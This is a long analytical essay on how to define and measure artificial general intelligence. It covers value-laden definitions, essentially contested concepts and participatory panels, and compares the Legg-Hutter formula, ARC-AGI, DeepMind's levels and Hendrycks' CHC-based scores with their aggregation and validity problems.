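The same researchers left out physical tasks without explaining why, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see no reason to think such tasks are harder to test. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak instead proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. Other choices are less visible. Most tests compare one system with one person, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity. Legg and Hutter count success at whatever goals an agent has, which leaves out the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI", they acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at keeping to facts, but did not explain why these abilities mattered less.

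Some of the choices on the list have less to do with values than the paper suggests. A few researchers have looked in AI systems for an equivalent of *g*, the single factor that some psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the statistical method behind *g* cannot rule out other explanations of the same pattern. This is a good objection, but it concerns evidence, so statisticians are the right people to judge it. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, offers a stricter test, on which a choice is value-laden only if the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit fails this test because it has no such consequences. Leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI meets both conditions,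 because no experiment could show that it belongs there, and a law triggered by AGI might then not cover what happens to builders and carers.

Even so, value choices alone do not give other people a right to share in them. A novelist makes value choices on every page and need not consult anyone. The right also depends on whether the choices give someone power over other people. Alexandrova and Fabian describe three things that researchers can do with a thick concept: strip it down to a technical term, fill in the values themselves, or settle the values through a political process that includes the people affected. They think that the first can be acceptable in highly theoretical work, and the second when a finding holds under any reasonable definition. They insist on the political process mainly when research is close to policy. Their example is British research on wellbeing that identified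 mental illness as the strongest influence on life satisfaction and recommended more therapy. That recommendation could do harm if an official made therapy a condition of unemployment benefit. By the same reasoning, a laboratory may define AGI as it likes in its own research plan, but a legislature that writes the term into a statute should consult more people.

### Choosing abilities and detecting them

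One reply is that values may decide which abilities matter, but not whether a system has them. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with a similar contrast. People who disagree about whether a picture is in oils or tempera normally agree on what those words mean, so they can settle the matter by examining the paint. Examining the paint may not settle whether the picture is a work of art. The philosopher Ernest Nagel likewise distinguished appraising from characterising. A scientist who reports that an animal is anaemic by an agreed standard is characterising it, and need not judge whether anaemia is bad.

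The reply is correct, but people can overstate what it shows. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) admits that the label "True Intelligence" is evaluative, but claims that the five architectural conditions behind it are not. Whether a machine meets each condition may well be a matter of fact, but the decision to make those five, and no others, the mark of true intelligence still needs a defence. Alexandrova and Fabian add that scientists who treat a thick term as purely technical remain responsible for foreseeable misuse, because other people still hear praise or blame in it. This is a reason to be careful with the word "AGI", though it does not make a memory test any less factual.

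A second reply is that every measure in science involves choices, and many work well. Statisticians can assign the carbon dioxide from making a car to the country that built it or to the country that bought it. Both figures are useful, but for different questions about responsibility. LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026) describes a study of economic inequality in which Alessandra Basso and Anna Alexandrova found that the demands on a measure conflict and require case-by-case compromises. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can accept all this, because they don't consider value assumptions a flaw in a definition. They object to definers who leave those assumptions unstated or settle them without the people affected.

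Ohnesorge's own argument is more damaging, because it suggests that sharing the choices can make the measurement worse. The first widely used scales of earthquake size ranked the effects of shaking at a given place. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic", and scientists often designed such scales with citizens of earthquake regions. The results helped scientists map dangerous areas, but nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 7 to 9. In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake one number, calculated from the largest swing on a seismogram and the distance to the epicentre. A later scale uses the earthquake's moment, which is the area of the fault that slipped, multiplied by the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. Seismologists could now compare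 earthquakes anywhere in the world. According to Ohnesorge, they achieved this by setting aside what residents cared about, and he doubts that they could have done it otherwise.

We can't tell from one history how often this happens. Seismologists also turned out to need both kinds of scale. The new numbers were of little use for mapping local danger, so in this century seismologists revived the older kind, with reports from residents. Ohnesorge's argument is also about scales where the differences between scores have a definite size. An AGI score averaged over many abilities would need that property, but a list of abilities with a pass mark for each needs only a reliable way to tell whether a system is above the mark. Citizens could therefore choose the list without ruining the measurement.

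### Whether AGI is an essentially contested concept

People who find that they mean different things by a word can usually agree on one meaning or use two words. Gallie thought that for some concepts they will do neither, and with good reason. He imagined a championship without points or judges, in which teams play a game like skittles in different styles, one relying on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best. At any moment one team has the most and loudest supporters, and everyone may admit that it is the effective champion, but the other supporters do not concede that it plays best. Gallie called concepts of this kind essentially contested, and his real examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. In paraphrase, he set seven conditions:

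1. The concept credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.
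6. All parties trace the concept to an original example, or exemplar, whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between the parties plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was good in the exemplar.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the last two because a word that is merely muddled could also meet the first five. In his sports example, this would happen if the supporters were wrong to think that all the teams were playing the same game.

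AGI comes close to meeting the first five conditions. Saying that a company has built AGI credits it with a feat, even if the speaker expects the feat to end badly. Most definitions involve several abilities but rank them differently. OpenAI's Charter puts paid work first, while Hendrycks and colleagues put mental abilities such as memory and reasoning first. What counts as AGI has also changed with circumstances, since common definitions dropped physical skill while robots struggled with it. The fifth condition probably holds for specialists, because researchers who publish definitions generally know the rival ones and argue against them. It probably fails for much of the public, because someone who assumes that everybody means the same thing by "AGI" is not arguing against another definition.

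It is more doubtful that AGI has a shared exemplar. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's properties in AGI but leaves this one undecided. The best candidate is the human mind, which the founders of AI set out to match. Gallie was lenient about exemplars, and for democracy he accepted a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. A researcher who stresses memory and one who stresses learning could both claim to be following the human example. But someone who defines AGI by the share of paid work that machines can do may not care whether the machines resemble a mind, and would then be using the same term for a different concept.

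The seventh condition depends on whether rivalry over the word has improved AI research. The rivalry has produced some good tests, including puzzles that expose weaknesses other benchmarks miss. But Gallie allowed that such a rivalry could also frustrate the activity it was supposed to encourage, and some critics think this has happened.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the concept altogether. In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she says that general intelligence refers to nothing real and compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If Vallor is right, people could still decide together what they want machines to be able to do, but they would have no reason to call the resulting list AGI.

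If AGI does meet all seven conditions, however, better evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute, as Aguilera Briones predicts even from a partial fit. That would not make measurement hopeless. Democracy is one of Gallie's own examples, and Shah's *Recentring the demos in the measurement of democracy* describes several teams, including her own at International IDEA, that compete to assess it. Meeting the conditions also would not mean that a vote could find the correct definition. A definition chosen by a panel would be like the effective champion, which the losers can accept for practical purposes while still arguing that another is better.

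### The case against AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart were already working with a larger group on a position paper about AGI when they wrote *Unsocial Intelligence*. That paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), urges researchers to give up AGI as their overall aim. It identifies six "traps" that lead researchers to choose goals badly, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

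They call the first the illusion of consensus: people share a term and wrongly suppose that they share a goal. An example comes from Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, an interview with three members of the group. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, wondered what people who heard this thought he was talking about. The other five traps are:

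- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can properly test. One research team took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical priorities. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", the measure that Legg and Hutter built on their definition.
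- Goal lottery: luck or incentives, rather than merit, determine which goals people adopt. Researchers chase top scores on benchmarks because these bring money and reputation, even where the scores predict little about real use.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but no such conditions exist for a system that is supposed to work in any environment.
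- Normalised exclusion: the people who set the goals leave out communities and disciplines that could improve them. Image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and the fault persisted more than eight years later.

The examples are convincing evidence that these problems exist in AI research, but weaker evidence that the idea of AGI makes them worse, since faulty photo software does not stem from a theory of general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem classed as bad science also occurs without AGI, but that the vagueness of the term makes them much worse. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by checking whether papers that present their results as progress towards AGI state exactly what they tested less often than similar papers that make no such claim. Blili-Hamelin also acknowledged that many accounts of AGI are "incredibly thoughtful".

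The group recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different routes, and let more people help choose them, including users, experts from other fields, those whom the results affect and the workers who label data. In Mitchell's earlier work on assistive technology, for example, the goal was to help particular people do particular things, which a team can check. The group concedes that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps, but replies that people often embrace AGI because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have a common goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and would need the same work to make it specific. Their advice is also meant for researchers, and a judge who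 has to interpret a contract that already contains the word cannot drop it.

### A question that participants can answer

For those who still need a definition, *Unsocial Intelligence* sketches some alternatives to letting developers set it. One is a contextual definition, which would judge a system's intelligence by how well it performs among the people and institutions around it, for instance by observing a tutoring system in a real classroom rather than relying on an exam alone. *Unsocial Intelligence* admits that this may make systems harder to compare.

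Another argument is democratic and draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a way for a society to apply its intelligence to shared problems. In a study of community forestry in India and Nepal, women were the main users of the forests, but many forestry groups admitted only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had housework to do. As a result, these groups managed the forests less fairly and less efficiently. Office workers may have knowledge about AI comparable to the women's knowledge of the forests, since they know better than benchmark writers what their jobs consist of.

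The paper's participatory proposals would include people whom AI is likely to harm. Its authors argue that publishing the value choices would not be enough, and they cite reports by the UN's climate panel. Developed countries supply 89% of government reviews of the panel's summaries for policymakers, and a reader without training in carbon accounting cannot work out what a different value choice would have changed. The paper's authors do not want a referendum on every issue, and they mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates a subject at length.

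The climate example also shows a limit of participation. If lay readers cannot trace the effects of an accounting rule, a lay panel cannot sensibly choose between two ways of scoring a memory test. Alexandrova and Fabian therefore divide the work between members of the public, who know most about what a concept should cover and what it is like to be measured, and researchers, who know how to build a scale. They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to define "thriving". Participation also takes time. *The thick and thin of public involvement* (Tennison, 2025) contrasts "thin" involvement, which collects people's surface-level instincts, with "thick" involvement, in which people think hard about something complicated.

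It is also unclear whom to consult. Ohnesorge notes that some philosophers would consult only the users and subjects of a measure, while others prefer the values of the whole public. AGI could affect nearly everyone alive, so "those affected" does not narrow the choice until somebody says what the definition is for.

### A worked example

Suppose a state drafts a law that will pay for office workers to retrain once "AGI" arrives. The state chooses fifty residents by lot, reserving some of the places for office workers. The organisers ask them what an AI system would have to be able to do before office workers in the state should get this help, rather than what AGI is. After several weekends with workers, employers and researchers, the panel picks five abilities and sets the threshold at matching an experienced office worker on four of them.

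Testers then turn each ability into a task. For keeping track of a client, they write 200 fictional case files that grow over six months, and at the end they question both the system and a group of workers. Before they start, they ask the panel whether the system may keep notes. The panel says yes, because workers do. If the testers had decided this alone, they would have changed the definition without anyone noticing. They report these results:

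| Ability | Experienced worker | System | System's lead and margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a letter that a client can understand | 80 | 91 | +11 ± 3 |
| Find the errors in a set of accounts | 76 | 84 | +8 ± 4 |
| Learn new office software from its manual | 70 | 79 | +9 ± 4 |
| Finish a month-long project | 74 | 77 | +3 ± 6 |
| Keep track of a client for six months | 81 | 70 | −11 ± 5 |

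The system is clearly above the mark on three abilities and clearly below it on client tracking, so the verdict depends on the project, where it beat the mark by less than the margin of error. The testers can narrow that margin by running more projects, but the results can't settle how sure the state should be before it pays. Philosophers of science call this a problem of inductive risk. The more harm a mistake would do, the more reason there is for values to influence how much evidence people demand. *Unsocial Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to definitions of AGI.

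The panel can decide before the tests begin how to treat an unclear result. If its members think that paying too late would do more harm than paying too early, they can count an ability as reached unless the tests clearly show otherwise. The system then has four of the five abilities, and the payments start. If they care more about the budget, they can require a clear pass, and the system then has only three. The panel cannot declare by vote that the system keeps track of clients just because its members like using it, and the testers cannot drop that ability because it takes six months to test.

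The panel's list applies only to this fund. A neighbouring state with many home carers might include lifting a patient safely in its list, and reach a different verdict on the same machine. Lists that vary this way are acceptable in a law about local entitlements, but they are much less useful to a researcher who needs fixed criteria to compare machines from different countries and years.

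## The view that AGI needs explicit scientific criteria

Many scientists think that everyone who uses the term AGI needs fixed criteria, not only researchers who compare machines. They think a claim that AGI has arrived means little until somebody names a test the system could have failed.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If a user then finds that the system forgets a client's name overnight, Huang and Brockman can reply that memory was never part of what they meant. A sceptic who gives no definition can likewise discount each task once a machine masters it, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost".

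The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. Defining AGI as scoring above the median adult on ten named tests makes the claim that a given system is AGI testable in this way, because one low score would refute it. A sceptic who accepts the definition would have to concede that a system is AGI if it passes all ten. People who agree that AGI needs a test may still disagree about what the test should measure.

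### Success in every computable environment

The most abstract proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. They began with their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

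The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, which responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with the condition that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
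- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

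The formula rewards breadth, as an example with invented complexities shows. Suppose only three environments existed: a button game of 3 bits, a playground slide of 5 bits and chess at 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million. A chess computer that earned the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.000001. A crude learner that earned 0.9 in the button game, 0.6 on the slide and nothing at chess would score 0.9/8 + 0.6/32, or about 0.13. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and rank Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

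Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a ten-thousand-bit program that goes through all strings of digits in order and prints the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. But the ten-thousand-bit program would then be a description of that string, so the string's complexity could not be more than ten thousand bits. This is a contradiction, so no program can work out K for every string.

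Legg and Hutter think the definition is still useful despite this. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, although they can only check a sequence for some patterns. In the same way, researchers could test an agent on a large sample of environments and replace K with a measure they can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo had already done something similar with the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles of known complexity. In a puzzle of complexity 9, the test-taker has to give the next letter after a, d, g, j. People have taken the C-Test, which only requires them to spot patterns. Legg and Hutter think a good test should also require the agent to act.

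The choice of programming language is more troubling, because the length of the shortest program depends on it. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, as long as the language was simple. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike proved that a badly chosen language can give even a simple program a score close to the maximum. The formula therefore gives one exact ranking only after somebody has chosen the language.

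The formula is also of little help in deciding whether AGI has arrived, because it has no threshold and nobody knows how a human would score. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

### Learning new skills from little experience

Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of stored answers. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought this difference was central. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A high score may therefore reflect the developers' effort rather than the system's intelligence.

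Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Two students might get the same mark in a Polish exam, one after a month of lessons and the other after ten years in Warsaw. The mark measures their Polish, but the time they needed is better evidence of how well they learn. Chollet's formula roughly divides the difficulty of the new task, given what the system has seen before, by the sum of its built-in knowledge and its experience. The formula uses the same kind of complexity as universal intelligence, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

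His puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are a practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each pair shows a closed green outline whose inside turns yellow. The new grid contains two outlines, one with a gap, and the solver should fill only the closed one. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. This makes differences in prior knowledge between people and machines matter less. Because the rules vary and the final test puzzles are secret, a system should not be able to succeed by remembering answers.

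The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small interactive games in 2026. The AGI Society explains that the agent gets no instructions in words, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize can replay each action beside the model's reasoning, as its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes, so researchers can see where a model misunderstood the game.

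The puzzles control how many examples a solver sees within each task, but not what it saw before. A model may have trained on millions of similar puzzles, and that experience should count against it in Chollet's formula, but no one can detect it from the score alone. ARC Prize itself warns that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI. Chollet has suggested another criterion, that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Under this criterion, a single such task would refute a claim of AGI, but confirming the claim would require people to keep looking and find none.

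### Ranking machines among people

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, classifies AI systems on a grid by their generality and their performance compared with people. Its examples reflect the systems of that year.

| Level of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | Calculator software | Online services in which people do the tasks |
| 1: emerging, at least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
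| 2: competent, at least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: expert, at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| 4: virtuoso, at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: superhuman, better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The grid replaces the question of whether a system is AGI with the question of which level it has reached. ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI" in 2023, while "competent AGI" was closer to most earlier definitions of AGI. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are fluent in English. But because the paper did not list the tasks, nobody can place a general system in the grid with any precision.

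Two and a half years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The taxonomy describes what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine need not remember the way a brain does.

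In their procedure, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, vary in format and difficulty, and be open to independent checks. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The result is a cognitive profile of ten percentages, each with an estimate of its uncertainty.

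Legg co-wrote the paper, although in 2007 he and Hutter had objected to measuring machines against people. They pointed out that an IQ is by definition a rank within a group, and that some machines may be so far beyond the group that a rank reveals little about them. DeepMind's profile has this limitation because it cannot distinguish a system slightly better than everyone in the sample from one a thousand times better. However, it does show how a system compares with people, which universal intelligence cannot yet do.

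Burnell and colleagues do not set one threshold for AGI. They say that a system below the human median on any faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. The second condition is much harder to meet than it sounds. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. More people would in practice, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. But even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, and the scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would do so. The other ten would have significant cognitive weaknesses by the framework's standard for machines. A system above all ten medians is therefore more evenly capable than a typical adult.

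When the framework appeared, it also lacked many of the tests it needs. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to help build the missing tests.

### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues published a scheme that testers could apply immediately. They took its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

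Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
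| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These totals are now history. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave no scores for later models.

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One question about long-term storage is "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" To test whether a model invents facts, an examiner can ask for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Mollick, call this unevenness "jagged".

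The scheme specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best questions available at the time, and a system does not pass just because it has solved the published examples. However, two testers may choose different questions and reach different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a tester's judgement was reasonable.

They also concede that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The division into ten abilities affects the score too. Long-term memory counts as two abilities, storage and retrieval. If these were combined into one, scored as the average of the two, GPT-5 would get 61% instead of 57%. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is a higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests, since a college degree is not enough.

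### What an average can hide

Adding up the scores lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which for ten abilities means multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. The table compares three invented systems, with scores out of 100.

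| System | Memory | Each of the other nine abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| No memory | 0 | 80 | 72 | 0 |
| Slight memory | 10 | 80 | 73 | 65 |

The arithmetic mean is the same for the even system and the one with no memory. The geometric mean gives the second system zero because it multiplies the scores together, and one of them is zero. But it then rises too much after a small improvement. When memory rises from 0 to 10, the geometric mean gains 65 points, while the arithmetic mean gains one.

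Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise method for combining the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. It uses a family of averages in which one number, *p*, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The average is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, the geometric mean when *p* is 0, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, when *p* is −1. As *p* falls further, the average approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58%, the total Fourati used, to 24%.

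Fourati justifies this by arguing that abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason, for example, and the weakest part of a machine often limits the whole. This is a good reason not to trust the arithmetic mean, but it doesn't explain why the range should be −1 to 1 in particular. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. That is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human abilities are not on the same scale.

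GPT-5's geometric mean depends heavily on how the calculation handles zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. With this floor, GPT-5's mean is 16%. Without it, the mean is 0%, and with a floor of one hundredth of full marks it would be about 39%. No experiment could show which floor is correct, since all three figures come from the same test results.

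Human cases show why insisting on the strict version would be wrong. A blind lawyer would get zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall, although she clearly has general intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American who could not form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, later scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test but needed care for the rest of his life. His memory impairment should count for little in judging whether he could reason, but for almost everything in judging whether he could run a project for a month. Setting a separate pass mark for each ability the purpose requires, as in the retraining law example, would avoid this problem.

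### Whether a test measures the ability

This arithmetic assumes that the scores measure the abilities they are named after. Psychologists check a test's construct validity partly by asking whether its scores predict what the ability should predict. IQ scores have some claim to validity because they predict how well people do in later study. A suitable check is harder to find for other kinds of mind. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

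A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Someone who passes a law exam can usually keep a client's papers in order, although the exam doesn't test this, because the two abilities tend to occur together in people. Nobody can assume the same of a machine. Legg and Hutter describe a program made of separate routines for number series, shape patterns and word analogies, which could get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless at anything else. CHC theory has the same limitation, since it describes which abilities occur together in people. Researchers would have to investigate separately whether machine abilities fall into the same ten groups.

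Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on questions very similar or identical to those on the test. Testers can guard against memorised answers by rewording the questions or keeping them secret, but these precautions work less well when a developer generates thousands of puzzles of the same type and trains a model on them. The model does learn to solve such puzzles, but its score no longer shows how well it would handle an unfamiliar type.

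In spring 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the second version of the ARC-AGI puzzles and 0.43% on the third. Both versions are supposed to measure how well a system copes with new problems, but if they measured only that, the scores should have been closer. The third version also requires exploration over many steps, so the model may have been good at finding rules in grids but bad at finding out what to do. That would be useful to know about the model, but it means that neither score alone measures the general ability to learn new skills.

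A low score can also mislead, because it can reflect the software connecting the model to the test as well as the model's ability. When ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The right score depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with its usual software.

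Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because users get the whole system and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. But they note that a history quiz measures search rather than memory if the system may use the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call such workarounds "capability contortions", which make a system look more general than it is. Their other example is a model that rereads a huge transcript of past conversations each time because it cannot store new memories. The workaround matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the system can learn, though a user who only wants the right answer may not mind it.

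### "Human-level" as a comparison with people

Even a valid score needs something to compare it with. Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and cannot serve as a formal definition. People differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of adding up abilities. People also aren't general in any strict sense. They fail at long sums that are trivial for a computer, and much of what they do well depends on the surroundings in which they learned it.

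Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to four things: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a scoring rule, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. The system must also meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, use of earlier experience on new tasks, and honest estimates of its own chance of success. If any of the four things is missing, the statement "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false.

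Whether a system qualifies as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose that a definition requires success on 95% of an office's tasks, and that a system can do everything except handle angry phone calls. The system passes if these calls are 3% of the work, but fails if a billing error raises them to 6%. Majumdar proves a general result of this kind and concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can overturn a verdict of AGI. But the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows, which is 5% in this example. A system close to that limit can fail after a smaller change, while one that fails very rarely has some margin.

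Another of Majumdar's theorems, based on Rice's theorem, a classic result about what programs can determine about other programs, is that no program can correctly decide from code alone, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This would rule out a perfect automatic certifier, including one inside the system itself. Testers could still give one system a thousand tasks and report its success rate with a margin of error, the kind of evidence engineers and doctors often rely on.

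Majumdar's main point is a good objection to careless claims, but not to explicit criteria. A definition can be relative and still be exact. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 70°C on top of Mount Everest, so its boiling point has a definite value only once somebody states the pressure. Similarly, a criterion such as "succeeds on at least 95% of these tasks, in these proportions, within an hour each", which has the same form as Majumdar's own definition, can be true or false of a machine.

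The same reply works for "human-level". A comparison can be sociological and still have an exact answer, as the median height of Norwegian adults does. Burnell and colleagues make theirs exact by specifying whom to sample, what tasks to set and which tools to allow, but the answer still depends on the people in the sample. When Lewis Terman adapted the first modern intelligence test for American use, he had to revise it because the norms for French children did not fit American children. Average scores on IQ tests also rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. A machine that just beat the median adult of 1950 might therefore fall short of the median adult of 2000, so a definition that measures machines against people needs to include the date of the sample.

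### What evidence can decide between the schemes

The same system can be judged differently under these schemes. A slow system loses up to a tenth of its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, while Burnell and colleagues would report its speed separately, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Chollet would count it against a system if it needed vast amounts of training data, while the other schemes measure only what the finished system can do.

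Evidence can help resolve some of these differences by showing that one set of tests is better than another for a stated purpose. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. If planning scores predicted success in month-long projects, and musical rhythm scores did not predict performance in office work, an employer would have reason to prefer a scheme that emphasised planning.

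Scientific criteria cannot determine what a definition of AGI should be used for. Chollet's measure is useful to a scientist who wants to understand learning, but an economist who wants to forecast employment has no reason to use it or a test of memory for digits. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not directly predict automation. The schemes make each meaning of AGI clearer, but, as with any explication, better data would not show that only one meaning is correct.

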